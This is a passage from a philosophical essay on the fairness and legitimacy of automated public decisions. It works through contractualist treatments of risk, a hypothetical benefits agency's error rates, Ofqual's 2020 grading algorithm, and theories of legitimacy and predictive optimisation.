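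Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger (2018) sets out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of each child. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine offers each child an expected 9.99. Someone who cared only about one of these children would choose it for her, whichever child she was. So Frick thinks we can justify the risky vaccine to all of them, including the thousand or so who will die. An ex post contractualist has to choose paralysis for everyone, because a death is worse for the child who dies than a paralysed leg is for any other child.

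The ex ante view looks better in this case, but Rüger shows that its verdicts can depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where cracking glass will leave each hostage with a minor but permanent disfigurement, a drop from 10 to 9.5. If we can see Zeta in the ordinary box, no contractualist would sacrifice her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Shooting at that box gives everybody an expected 9.62, against 9.52 for shooting at the others, so on the ex ante view we should let its occupant die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that acceptable.

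The ex post view avoids this result but seems to forbid too much. Debris from aircraft will eventually injure someone who never flies, and no passenger would suffer as much from a ban on flying as that person suffers from the injury. Endörfer thinks the view is less strict than it looks, partly because compensation can reduce the harm. Without compensation, though, it would constrain the agency very tightly. If the agency stopped no payments, 190 overclaims would cost each taxpayer very little, and no taxpayer's objection would be as strong as that of one entitled woman who couldn't pay her rent because her payments were stopped.

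Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualism in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If actual outcomes can ground objections, most public policy becomes hard to justify, but if only expected outcomes can, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. Fried is more critical in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), arguing that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if extended to ordinary risky conduct.

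### The claimants with irregular earnings

Suppose that caseworkers who read all 10,000 files would wrongly stop 40 payments, spread evenly among claimants, while the system wrongly stops ten, leaving aside any mistakes caseworkers make on escalated claims. The average risk falls from 0.4% to 0.1%. But eight of the ten errors affect the 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings, such as seasonal workers, whose risk doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. The last column of the table shows a mixed procedure, in which caseworkers handle the claims of irregular earners and the system handles the rest.

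| Wrong stops among | Caseworkers only | System | Mixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 irregular earners | 4 (0.4%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| 9,000 other claimants | 36 (0.4%) | 2 (0.02%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| All 10,000 | 40 (0.4%) | 10 (0.1%) | 6 (0.06%) |

If the agency counts only wrong stops, the system clearly does better than the caseworkers. It also does better on the ex post view, because the worst thing that happens to anyone is a wrong stop either way, and Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break ties between equally serious burdens, although some contractualists dispute this.

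The ex ante view leads to a different answer. Adopting the system raises an irregular earner's risk by 0.40 percentage points, while keeping the caseworkers would leave any other claimant's risk 0.38 points higher than it would be under the system. If we compare the claimants one to one, the irregular earner has a slightly stronger objection.

So the ex ante view can differ from adding up losses. But the two are equivalent if the agency describes everyone's risk as 0.1%, because that figure is ten wrong stops divided by 10,000 people, and the procedure with the lowest average always has the lowest total. Fried's objection is therefore fair against an agency that relies on averages.

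Still, 0.02 points is a small margin. If reading every file delayed everybody's payment by a week, the delay would probably matter more. The comparison also leaves out how many people gain. With nine million other claimants instead of 9,000, the system would spare about 34,000 people a wrong stop, yet the objection of one irregular earner would still be stronger by the same 0.02 points. Frick concedes that his view goes too far in cases like this, and would let other principles, such as concern for people's general well-being, override it. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and points out that ex post contractualists could use the same principles to avoid any unwelcome implications of their own view.

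The mixed procedure makes much of this dispute unnecessary. It produces the fewest wrong stops and leaves nobody at greater risk than the caseworkers would. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk. By that principle, an irregular earner can reject the current system if the extra reading doesn't put too heavy a burden on anyone else.

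### Which risk the agency may quote

If she complains, the agency cannot justify her risk by replying that the average claimant's risk of a wrong stop has fallen from 0.4% to 0.1%. Her own risk has risen, and the agency has her earnings on file. Frick considers a vaccine that is bound to fail certain children, whom doctors could identify only with a very expensive test. He thinks the doctors may use the vaccine without the test, given "justifiable limits on the resources" that we can expect them to spend on finding out more. The agency cannot appeal to such limits, because sorting its past mistakes by type of earnings would cost very little.

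An agency that had never sorted people by their risk of error could quote 0.1% to each of them in good faith, which gives it a reason not to sort them. The opaque boxes raise the same problem. Frick's limit on resources helps, because it excuses ignorance only when removing it would take substantial resources.

But it is not obvious why she should accept 0.8% either. When the agency stops her payment, it also knows her score, and one in twenty claimants scored above 0.9 is entitled to the money. The 0.8% is relevant to choosing the procedure, before any claim has a score, while the one in twenty is relevant to stopping her payment without a review. The agency should justify both choices to her.

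She might go further. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a version of the ex ante view that discounts complaints by objective risk rather than by risk relative to what people know. Software of this kind usually gives the same output for the same data, so she could argue that the wrong stop was certain once the agency had her file and its model, and that her complaint should therefore not be discounted. If so, her position resembles that of a child whom the vaccine was bound to fail. This argument would bring the ex ante view close to the ex post view for much automation, and the ex ante view would then also risk forbidding too much.

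Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This fits the example well, because eight irregular earners lose their payments but all 1,000 live with a doubled risk. That risk gives someone without savings reason to worry even if her own payment never stops.

### What could answer her complaint

One answer is to set a higher threshold for irregular earners, so that a caseworker reads more of their files. The agency's own rule may already require this, depending on why the mistakes are concentrated among these earners.

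Suppose only 40 of the 200 automatic stops involve irregular earners, and eight of the 40 are wrong, or one in five. If those claims also had a mean score of 0.95, the scores were much too high for this group, and corrected scores would average 0.80. Reading all 40 files would count as 40 × 0.5 = 20, and a caseworker who made no mistakes would prevent eight wrong stops, which count as 8 × 5 = 40. By its own weights, the agency should read the files, even without Scanlon's argument.

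Now suppose that 160 of the 200 stops involve irregular earners. Eight of these 160 stops would be wrong, which is one in twenty, the same rate as among the other 40, so the scores can be calibrated for both groups. Reading the 160 files would count as a loss of 80 and still prevent a loss of only 40. An auditor who applied the expected-loss rule would find nothing to correct, although these claimants' risk has doubled.

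Here the contractualist test makes a difference. The net cost of reading the files equals that of 40 missed overclaims. If each overclaim is worth £1,000 and there are 30 million taxpayers, each taxpayer pays a little over a tenth of a penny. An extra risk of 0.4 percentage points on a £1,000 payment costs each irregular earner about £4 in expectation, before counting the hardship that a wrong stop causes. No taxpayer has as strong an objection as an irregular earner does. The result could change if caseworkers had to neglect other claimants to read these files, because some of those claimants might then have an equally strong objection. A threshold of, say, 0.975 for the group would reduce the work by leaving the clearest cases automatic.

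The agency could also compensate people. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Full compensation would be $500,000. Since everyone living under the flight path has a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury, paying each of them 50 cents beforehand has the same expected value. On the ex ante view, a person who is neutral about risk has no reason to prefer compensation after an injury, and she should prefer the advance payment if it were a dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

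For irregular earners, the corresponding choice is between £8 for each of the 1,000 and £1,000 for each of the eight. They have good reason to be risk-averse, since £1,000 when the rent is due is worth far more to them than £8 in an ordinary week. Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment would still be the better option. At £50 each it would cost the agency £50,000 instead of £8,000, but a contractualist cannot object to the higher total if no single taxpayer notices the difference. That seems right about the theory, though few agencies would pay six times as much for a scheme that leaves the victims uncompensated.

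Paying the eight is hard because the agency has to find out who they are. A claimant who gives up and borrows from her family will get nothing. Money may also not make up for an eviction. Nor does compensation make every risk acceptable. In Endörfer's example, somebody aims a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at strangers' legs, pulls the trigger and pays for any injuries. People can reject that because of the kind of conduct it is, whatever they receive afterwards. They could probably reject an agency's conduct for the same reason if it accused claimants of fraud on a score alone and compensated them when it was wrong.

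Restoring payments quickly reduces the harm of a wrong stop. Suppose that a wrong stop counts as 5 if it lasts six weeks but only 1 if it lasts three days. Under the system with fast restoration, an irregular earner's expected burden is 0.8% × 1 = 0.008. Under caseworkers with slow restoration it is 0.4% × 5 = 0.02, so the system leaves her better off even though her risk of a wrong stop is twice as high. She can reply that the agency could also correct caseworkers' mistakes quickly, reducing her burden to 0.004. The agency then needs to show that it can restore payments quickly only because the system has freed its staff. The low value for a three-day stop also assumes that she has enough money to last three days.

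A lottery could help with borderline cases. If caseworkers have time to read only half of the files scored between 0.90 and 0.92, the agency has little reason to prefer one file to another, and drawing lots gives each claimant the same chance of having their file read. A lottery wouldn't prevent more mistakes than another way of choosing half of the files, but it would avoid passing over the same people every time, as a fixed rule such as reading the shortest files first would. The lottery should decide only who gets a review, because a claimant who meets the legal conditions has a right to the money, not just to a fair chance of receiving it.

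### When many institutions use one model

Chance matters more when the same people face similar decisions again and again. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by arguing that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or a lender usually wrongs nobody. By "arbitrary" they mean that the method serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. For example, an employer's software might reject everyone who went to one college because the few graduates of that college in her records happened to be poor workers. She loses good staff, but she has no duty to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong them if she had promised to use other criteria or rejected people because of their race, but the wrong would then lie in the broken promise or the discrimination.

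This changes when many decision-makers use the same model. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model on the same application, the chance is one in five. The expected number of wrong rejections is two in either case, so counting expected errors would not distinguish the cases. But being shut out of work altogether is much more than ten times as bad as one rejection, and contractualists of either kind can take that into account.

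Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary model has none, and serving employers well may not be justification enough. Breaking up a dominant supplier might not solve the problem, because rival firms often train their models on the same data, which leads to the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman point out that medical researchers have trained deep-learning models disproportionately on data from patients in three American states, so hospitals in the other 47 may share the same errors.

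They recommend randomising among models that perform about equally well. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are well qualified. One model identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all except Alice. If every employer used the first model, Juan would never reach a shortlist. If each decision used a model drawn at random, both would reach some shortlists, and employers would lose little or nothing. Randomising helps only to the extent that the models differ. If all the models had learned from records in which irregular earnings looked suspicious, choosing among them at random would do little for the 1,000 claimants.

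Creel and Hellman tolerate single arbitrary decisions, but their reasoning does not extend easily to the agency. They discuss fields where no specific criteria bind the decision-maker, whereas the law specifies whom a benefits agency must pay. A job applicant whom one employer overlooks can also try another, but a claimant usually has only one agency. Their point about scale still applies in full. If the offices for housing support and disability payments bought the agency's model and made the same eight mistakes, eight people would each lose three sources of income. Independent models with the same error rate would also lead to 24 wrongly stopped payments, but these would probably affect nearly 24 different people.

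### The school grades of August 2020

England tried a policy of this kind on school-leavers in 2020. On 18 March the government announced that it was cancelling the summer exams because of the coronavirus. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report by the exams regulator Ofqual, pupils would instead receive grades based on an assessment of what they would most probably have achieved.

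Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most A levels, the exams on which university places depend, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It predicted how many pupils at a school should get each grade in a subject, based on the school's recent results and adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in rank order. If the model predicted one A and five Bs for a class, the top-ranked pupil got the A and the next five got Bs. In very small classes, where past results were too few to be useful, pupils received the grades their teachers had submitted.

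Ofqual's public assurances were mostly about totals. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), it told schools that exam boards would determine any adjustments "precisely" for each subject in each school, and that universities could be confident in the results. It would publish the model's exact details only on results day. In a letter of 6 August, which Parliament published, Ofqual added that national results would be similar to the previous year's, with a rise of about 2% at A level because it had been lenient where it had a choice. A model can meet such targets while giving many pupils the wrong grades. When Ofqual tested its model on the 2019 results, the model failed to predict the exact grade in a large minority of cases.

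On results day, 13 August, nearly two in five A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. These lower grades were not necessarily all wrong, since teachers' predictions tend to be generous. But pupils protested that the model had judged them by their schools' past results. Private schools, which have more very small classes, were more likely to keep their teachers' grades. Four days later Ofqual and the government abandoned the model, and Ofqual's chair acknowledged that it had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil finally received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's.

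An outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results had the clearest complaint. If the model predicted no top grades for her school, she could not get one however good she was. Her risk was far above the average, and anyone who understood the model could have known this beforehand. Ofqual said it adjusted grades so that pupils would compete fairly with those from earlier and later years. Generous grading would have made everyone's grades worth slightly less, but for any one of those other pupils this was a much smaller burden than losing a university place. An exam that autumn would have come too late for a place that started in September. Under either version of the contractualist test, she could probably reject the policy unless it included a fast way of correcting grades like hers.

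The withdrawal is weak evidence for that verdict, because a government can give way to protests without accepting the protesters' reasons. The case also does not refute the agency's position, since pupils received the model's grades whether or not there were good grounds for confidence in them, and an engineer would object to that too. It does show that national averages were a poor answer to pupils who asked about their own grades. Some complaints also remained under the final rule. A pupil whose teachers had graded her cautiously might gain nothing from it, and she now had to compete for places with pupils whose teachers had been generous.

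## Legitimacy as an entitlement to make mistakes

Ofqual was England's exams regulator, so pupils could criticize its model without denying its authority over grades. The data firm that broke into the agency's payment system lacked legitimacy, the moral entitlement to make decisions about others, however few mistakes it made.

### Who decides, how, and to what end

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks three things about any exercise of power: whether the right person exercises it, whether she does so in the right way, and whether her ends are right. Stone and Mittelstadt call these the "who", "how" and "what" questions, and treat legitimacy as the answer to the first. In the agency's case, the "who" question is why this agency may stop a claimant's payment when her neighbour may not. The "how" question includes notice, consistency and the chance to appeal. The "what" question concerns the agency's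 purposes, since it may stop payments to prevent overclaims but not to punish the minister's critics.

Accuracy, efficiency and fairness describe how someone uses power, not what entitles her to it. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from her expertise, as *Democratic Authority*, a book of political philosophy, points out. Patients let doctors operate on them because doctors know more, but a surgeon who operated on someone who had refused would wrong him however skilful she was.

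Legitimacy also differs from justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports John Rawls's view that legitimacy demands less than justice, so a legitimate institution can still act unjustly. An illegitimate institution can also have good reason for what it does. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, which had no right to rule but had an overriding reason to enforce its law against murder. Likewise, if the agency lacked legitimacy, that alone would not mean the 190 overclaimers should get their payments back.

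The "who" and "how" questions affect each other. If the law lets the agency stop a payment only after writing to the claimant, stopping it without a letter exceeds the agency's power, so it is illegitimate as well as unfair. Fair treatment can therefore be necessary for the agency's entitlement, but it is not sufficient.

Joseph Raz gives good performance a larger role. On his view, one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. This account fits a safety inspector who tells a factory how to store chemicals better than it fits the agency's automatic stops, because a stop doesn't direct the claimant to do anything. The claimant also usually knows more than the agency does about who lives in her house and what they earn.

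### A right to err

The idea that legitimacy covers mistakes needs an argument, because people normally have no right to harm others by mistake. Viehoff (2022), in *Legitimate Injustice and Acting for Others*, starts from a difference in how we treat officials and private people. If police officers arrest an innocent suspect in good faith and follow the rules, most people think nobody may injure the officers to set the suspect free. But if a private citizen locked up the same suspect, in equally good faith and with equally reliable judgement, a bystander could use force against the citizen. The suspect suffers the same injury in both cases, so the difference must lie in the official's position.

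Viehoff's explanation is that a legitimate institution has a right to err, which is a right to make mistakes that harm interests that other people's rights ordinarily protect. The reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. Even a well-meaning institution will sometimes harm innocent people by mistake.
2. When a private person does this, the victim may usually avoid the harm or push its cost back onto the person responsible.
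3. It would be unfair to do the same to someone who was acting for the victim, and only for the victim's sake.
4. An institution that acts for its subjects in this way may therefore leave some of the cost of its mistakes with them.
5. So its subjects may not resist those mistakes in ways that would be permissible against anyone else.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which a household example makes plausible. Four housemates ask one of them to deal with the landlord. She misreads a date, and they lose £100 of their deposit. It would be mean to make her pay all of it, since she was doing the job for them. But if she had lost the money by betting with it, she should pay.

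A more familiar explanation of why people must put up with official mistakes is that resistance would harm third parties, such as fellow citizens who rely on the courts. Viehoff finds such explanations inadequate. For instance, they do not easily explain why resistance would be wrong if nobody else ever heard about it.

If a stranger took £1,000 from a claimant's bank account by mistake, she could take it back if she got the chance. But if a legitimate agency wrongly stops her payment, she may not make up the loss by claiming again in her sister's name. She has to appeal and wait, and the wait is part of the burden she bears. But the argument from fairness does not justify the agency in keeping the money once it knows of the mistake, or in running a slow appeals office.

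The right to err is also separate from authority, the power to bind people by making rules. The agency uses its authority when it requires claimants to report their earnings, and relies on its right to err when it misreads the report.

This right is hard for an institution to acquire, because the institution has to act for its subjects' sake. If the agency's software supplier received a share of the money saved by each stop, or a minister ordered more stops to meet a savings target before an election, the agency would be making its mistakes partly for somebody else's benefit. It would then not be entitled to leave claimants to bear the consequences. Viehoff concludes that many existing institutions lack the legitimacy they claim to have.

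The account has a problem when an institution does not claim to act for the people it makes decisions about. A state that uses software to screen visa applications makes decisions about foreigners, but mainly for the benefit of its own residents. On this account, it seems to have no right to make mistakes at the applicants' expense. That may be the correct conclusion about much of immigration control, or states may need some other justification there. A milder form of the problem arises inside the benefits agency. Even if the agency acts for claimants in general, the 1,000 irregular earners could reasonably doubt that it acts for them if it leaves them at twice their former risk because sorting the files is a nuisance.

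None of these conditions involves a threshold. Suppose the agency raised its threshold from 0.9 to 0.98, and wrong stops fell from ten to two. The data firm also made two wrong stops, and it was not entitled to make either. An entitlement to make mistakes that claimants have to put up with therefore cannot come from a threshold, which only determines how many mistakes someone will make.

One could avoid this conclusion by denying that a mistaken decision can ever be legitimate. Monaghan describes David Estlund's distinction between *correctness* theories, on which a political decision is legitimate if it is correct, and *fallibilist* theories, which allow legitimate errors. On a correctness theory, the agency was entitled to make 190 of its stops but not the other ten, and it could not tell at the time which were which. The data firm was entitled to 198 of its 200. A right to err avoids both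 results and gives the agency an answer to the ten people it stopped by mistake.

The threshold still matters indirectly, as evidence of good faith. If the agency could easily have used a threshold of 0.98 but kept 0.9 to save itself trouble, it would be hard to believe the agency was acting for the claimants' sake.

### The agency, the lender and the vendor

A private lender that refuses loans based on a score acts for its owners, so it has no right of this kind to make mistakes. It usually doesn't need one, because an applicant has no right to the lender's money and a mistaken refusal takes nothing that was hers. Creel and Hellman say something close to this about single arbitrary decisions. But if the lender's software wrongly records a missed payment and takes £500 from a borrower's account, the lender has to return the £500 and cover any resulting bank charges. The borrower has no reason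 to share the cost, because the lender was collecting the debt for itself.

The company that sells the agency its model is in a weaker position than either. It chooses which past claims the model learns from, and perhaps the default threshold. Stone and Mittelstadt count these choices as an exercise of power over decision subjects, so a single system may have several operators who each need an entitlement. COMPAS, the American risk tool, gave its maker Northpointe influence over pre-trial detention that had previously belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt have a similar worry about GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot that used ChatGPT to answer questions on British government websites, because it gave OpenAI some control over how the public deals with the government.

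Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) add in *Against Predictive Optimization* that public bodies often fail to notice that they are delegating policy when they buy such systems. The vendor's best defence is that it merely acts on the agency's behalf. This is convincing if the agency decides what the model should predict, sets the weights, tests the scores on its own claims and can drop the product, because the mistakes are then the agency's. If trade secrecy prevents the agency from examining the model, the vendor is deciding claims and the agency is only notifying claimants. If careless work by the vendor led to fifty wrong stops instead of ten, claimants would have no reason to accept the other forty, which they suffered for the sake of a company's profit.

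As Stone and Mittelstadt present his view, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks AI creates no new need for legitimation, either because institutions use it within systems that were already coercive or because it doesn't make coercion more pervasive. The agency, for example, could stop payments long before it had software. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the need for legitimation depends on new relations of power rather than on coercion. It arises whenever someone new acquires power over decision subjects or the power itself changes. They accept that old entitlements carry over, so an insurer or lender whose powers the law has already settled may need no further legitimation.

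That narrows the disagreement considerably. Himmelreich's argument does little to cover Northpointe, which was a new party. The case is harder when an agency builds its own model and the same officials run it under the same law. If that law told an officer to decide each claim, and no officer now opens the file before 200 of the payments stop, the power has probably changed enough to need fresh authority. If the software only put the files in date order, it would be unreasonable to demand an Act of Parliament. Stone and Mittelstadt say that the change must be substantial but don't say how to measure it, and Himmelreich's doubt is a useful check on treating every new office tool as a seizure of power.

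### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Where an automated decision does need an entitlement, the oldest proposed source is consent. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. The agency might therefore ask every claimant to tick a box accepting automated decisions.

Consent has to be informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt think consent to automated systems is often neither. People may not know that an institution uses software, and if they do, the explanations on offer may be incomplete or too technical. Better notices could solve part of this problem, but making consent voluntary is harder. There may be only one provider, as with a criminal court, or every provider may use similar software, or the alternative may be too far away to reach, as with some schools.

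People with little money have the fewest alternatives. A claimant with savings could leave the consent box unticked and live without the benefit for a while. A claimant with none has to tick it, and wrongly stopping the benefit would hurt her most. Locke allowed consent to be tacit, but it would be odd to infer from her need for food that she had agreed to the threshold. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate low-stakes systems at best, which might include a shop's discount scheme.

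Rawls instead holds that power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. They must justify those essentials by *public reasons*, which draw on widely shared beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science rather than on anyone's religion or philosophy of life. The test resembles Scanlon's, but Rawls applies it to a society's basic rules rather than to each action taken under them. Reuben Binns has proposed extending it to algorithmic decisions, so that an institution and the people it judges would have some common ground when they disagree.

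But shared reasons do not settle how much weight each error should get. Every reasonable claimant can agree that wrong stops are bad and that overclaims waste public money. To agree that a wrong stop should count as 5, and not as 3 or 20, they would also need to agree on how much harm a month without income does and what else the money could have bought. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about predictions of reoffending, where people differ over how to balance the two kinds of error. Rawls thought that many political questions fell outside the scope of public reason.

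Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. One is a fairly uniform group, such as a single profession, whose members may share enough beliefs to settle more of the details. The other comes from Iason Gabriel, who argues that some technical systems have become part of the basic structure of society, where public reasons do apply. A national benefits system may well be one of these systems. Public reasons would then require a safety net that treats citizens as equals. They could rule out a weight of 5 for members of one religion and 2 for members of another, but they would not settle whether the weight for everyone should be 5 or 20.

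Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. Living with other people always limits one's freedom, they argue, so the real objection to power is that it lets some people decide for the rest. Democracy answers this by giving everyone equal influence over the decision. It also works when disagreement persists. A claimant who thinks a wrong stop should count as 20 can accept 5 as the legitimate figure if she had as much say in it as anyone else.

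Stone and Mittelstadt answer several practical objections. Millions of people cannot vote on the design of software, but they can elect representatives, hold them to a programme and challenge their decisions. Voters and politicians don't understand machine learning, but they don't need to. Parliaments authorise insurance companies, set their capital requirements and forbid them to discriminate, without deciding anyone's premium. People in real democracies also have unequal influence, because money and education are unequally distributed. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that imperfect authorisation is better than none.

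The threshold depends on a judgement about how bad it is to leave an entitled person without money, even though it looks like a technical setting that a legislature could leave to experts. By Stone and Mittelstadt's reasoning, the public's representatives, or officials who answer to them, should make that judgement, and engineers should do only the arithmetic. A law saying only that the agency "may use automated means" would therefore authorise less than the agency might suppose.

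Equal influence also doesn't protect people who lose the vote. Other claimants outnumber irregular earners nine to one, and a majority could knowingly prefer the system that puts the risk on the minority. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that democratic authorisation doesn't guarantee fair results. An agency with that authorisation could explain to an irregular earner why it was entitled to make the decision, but it would still need to justify doubling her risk.

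### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues reach a conclusion about legitimacy without adopting a theory of it. They assume only that a decision-making system must at least deliver what its promoters promise, usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If it doesn't, the people who run it have misled the public and are exceeding the power entrusted to them.

They criticise *predictive optimisation*, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and decide about her on that basis. A college practises it if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it applies a hand-written rule about test scores or uses a model that imitates its past admissions officers. The invented agency falls just outside the definition, because whether a claim is an overclaim is a fact about the present, but several of the criticisms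 still apply to the agency.

Wang and colleagues found 47 possible cases in 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests. They picked eight that were widespread, had serious consequences, were still in use and were documented well enough to assess. The eight predict pre-trial risk (COMPAS), child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, creditworthiness, suicide, medical need and life-insurance risk. They then tested each against seven criticisms.

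| Criticism | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
| The thing predicted differs from the thing that matters | A medical tool predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it, and people with poor access to care cost less |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
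| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, with access to 137 features, did about as well as a simple model with two |
| Performance differs between groups | If groups offend at different rates, calibrated but imperfect scores cannot give them equal false positive rates |
| Real means of challenge use up the savings | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse |
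| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

They report that all seven criticisms apply to all eight systems, and argue that better engineering cannot remove these faults without giving up what made the approach attractive. The evidence is uneven. They class it as partial or circumstantial, which includes studies of similar systems and their own reasoning, in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and criticism, including all seven for life insurance. This makes a good case that the faults are likely wherever people use such systems, but a weaker one that each of the eight has every fault. The eight are also not a random sample of the 47.

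From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is presumptively illegitimate. At present, campaigners and journalists have to show that each system does harm. Under the proposal, the developer and the institution would first have to answer 27 questions about the seven faults. The presumption can be rebutted, and it matters less when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. It is stronger when the decision-maker is a public body, the consequences are severe, the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity, or people cannot go elsewhere. All four conditions apply to the benefits agency, so it would find the presumption hard to rebut.

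Stone and Mittelstadt worry that arguments of this kind make performance seem like the only issue, though they acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. The two positions are broadly compatible, since a developer who answered all 27 questions would have shown that the system works, but whoever ran it would still need the right to do so.

The most serious objection is that people have the same faults. Judges generalise too, as Chiao pointed out, and defendants who dress smartly for court are adapting to how the judge will assess them. Wang and colleagues themselves list the criticisms that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary. They cite a finding that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. That undermines any claim that the software is superior, but it doesn't show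 that defendants would be better off without it. Nobody has asked the agency's caseworkers to answer the 27 questions put to the developers, and on the earlier figures, if the agency kept the caseworkers while the developers answered, 30 more entitled people would lose their payments in each batch.

Institutions have alternatives to machine learning besides unaided human judgment. On many tasks, simple formulas that a clerk can calculate by hand are about as accurate. When a good is scarce, an institution can hold a lottery among everyone who qualifies or publish priority categories, as American authorities did for the first Covid-19 vaccines. People could see that healthcare workers and the old came first, argue about whether that was right, and work out when their own turn would come. For the agency, which owes money to everyone who qualifies, the most useful alternative is probably a simple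 points formula.

Wang and colleagues also accept that a system may be legitimate if no alternative would fix its faults without doing other serious harm. The objection therefore turns their argument into a comparison rather than defeating it. To make that comparison, an agency needs to know the error rates of both its caseworkers and its software.

There is still a reason to put more of the burden of proof on the software. The caseworker's entitlement doesn't depend on outperforming the software, but the agency's reason for replacing her was that the software would do better. If nobody can show that it does, the agency no longer has that reason.

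A claim to do better sometimes also hides a choice that somebody should have been consulted about. One well-known proposal was to use predictions of death within a year to decide which American patients should have hip and knee replacements. Its proponents calculated that withholding surgery from the riskiest tenth would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would wait for each futile operation averted, and that nobody had consulted the patients. The ratio might be defensible if the saved operations went to people who would benefit more. But it weighs one kind of error against another, like the agency's 5, and being good at prediction does not entitle anyone to choose it for the patients.

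### What people accept

Everything so far concerns legitimacy as a moral entitlement. Sociologists often use the word for *perceived legitimacy*, the belief that a decision-maker has that entitlement. Max Weber, the classic source, thought people may believe in a political order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. He wanted to explain why some orders last, and found that belief supports them better than habit or self-interest.

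Abiri uses "legitimacy" in this sense and argues that good performance does not produce acceptance by itself. Social media companies gave far more people the means to publish, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. Meta responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that gives reasoned rulings on what users may post. In Abiri's view, such procedures can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but they can't justify that company being the one with the power to do so.

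Experiments can measure which features of a decision change people's reactions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each read about a refugee who asked to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's course, followed by the authority's decision. For half the participants, an official had signed the decision. The other half learned that it was fully automated. Participants also received one of five kinds of explanation:

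- no reasons at all
- a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for the decision
- the criteria, with the reason for the result in this case
- the criteria, with what would have led to a different result

Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the two ratings were averaged. Across all the explanations, automated decisions scored 0.42 points lower than human ones. The gap was 0.58 without reasons and about 0.2 with reasons specific to the case. With case-specific reasons, it almost disappeared in the university scenario.

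The reasons mattered more than the decision-maker. Giving the specific reason for the result raised the fairness rating of automated decisions by 1.22 points and of human decisions by 0.82. By the same estimates, people rated an automated decision with a specific reason about 0.6 points fairer than a human decision without one. An agency that wants people to accept its decisions might do better to improve the explanations in its letters than to add an official's signature.

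Accuracy seems to be a less reliable route to legitimacy. According to Henning and Langenbach, earlier studies found that people often distrust algorithms even when they can see that the algorithms perform better. Other experiments indicate that a right to a hearing, or more human oversight, can make automated decisions seem fairer. However, some studies of traffic control and university admissions found that people preferred algorithms to humans.

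One result should make an agency cautious about using such findings to defend itself. The bare statement about applicable regulations told the applicant nothing, since an authority is supposed to follow the regulations anyway. It still raised the ratings by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for automated ones. In the university scenario, participants rated a human decision with this empty sentence about as fair as one with specific reasons, and fairer than one that listed the actual criteria. Whatever the sentence did to their opinions, it gave the student no better reason to accept her rejection. (What an applicant is owed by way of reasons is the subject of the next section.)

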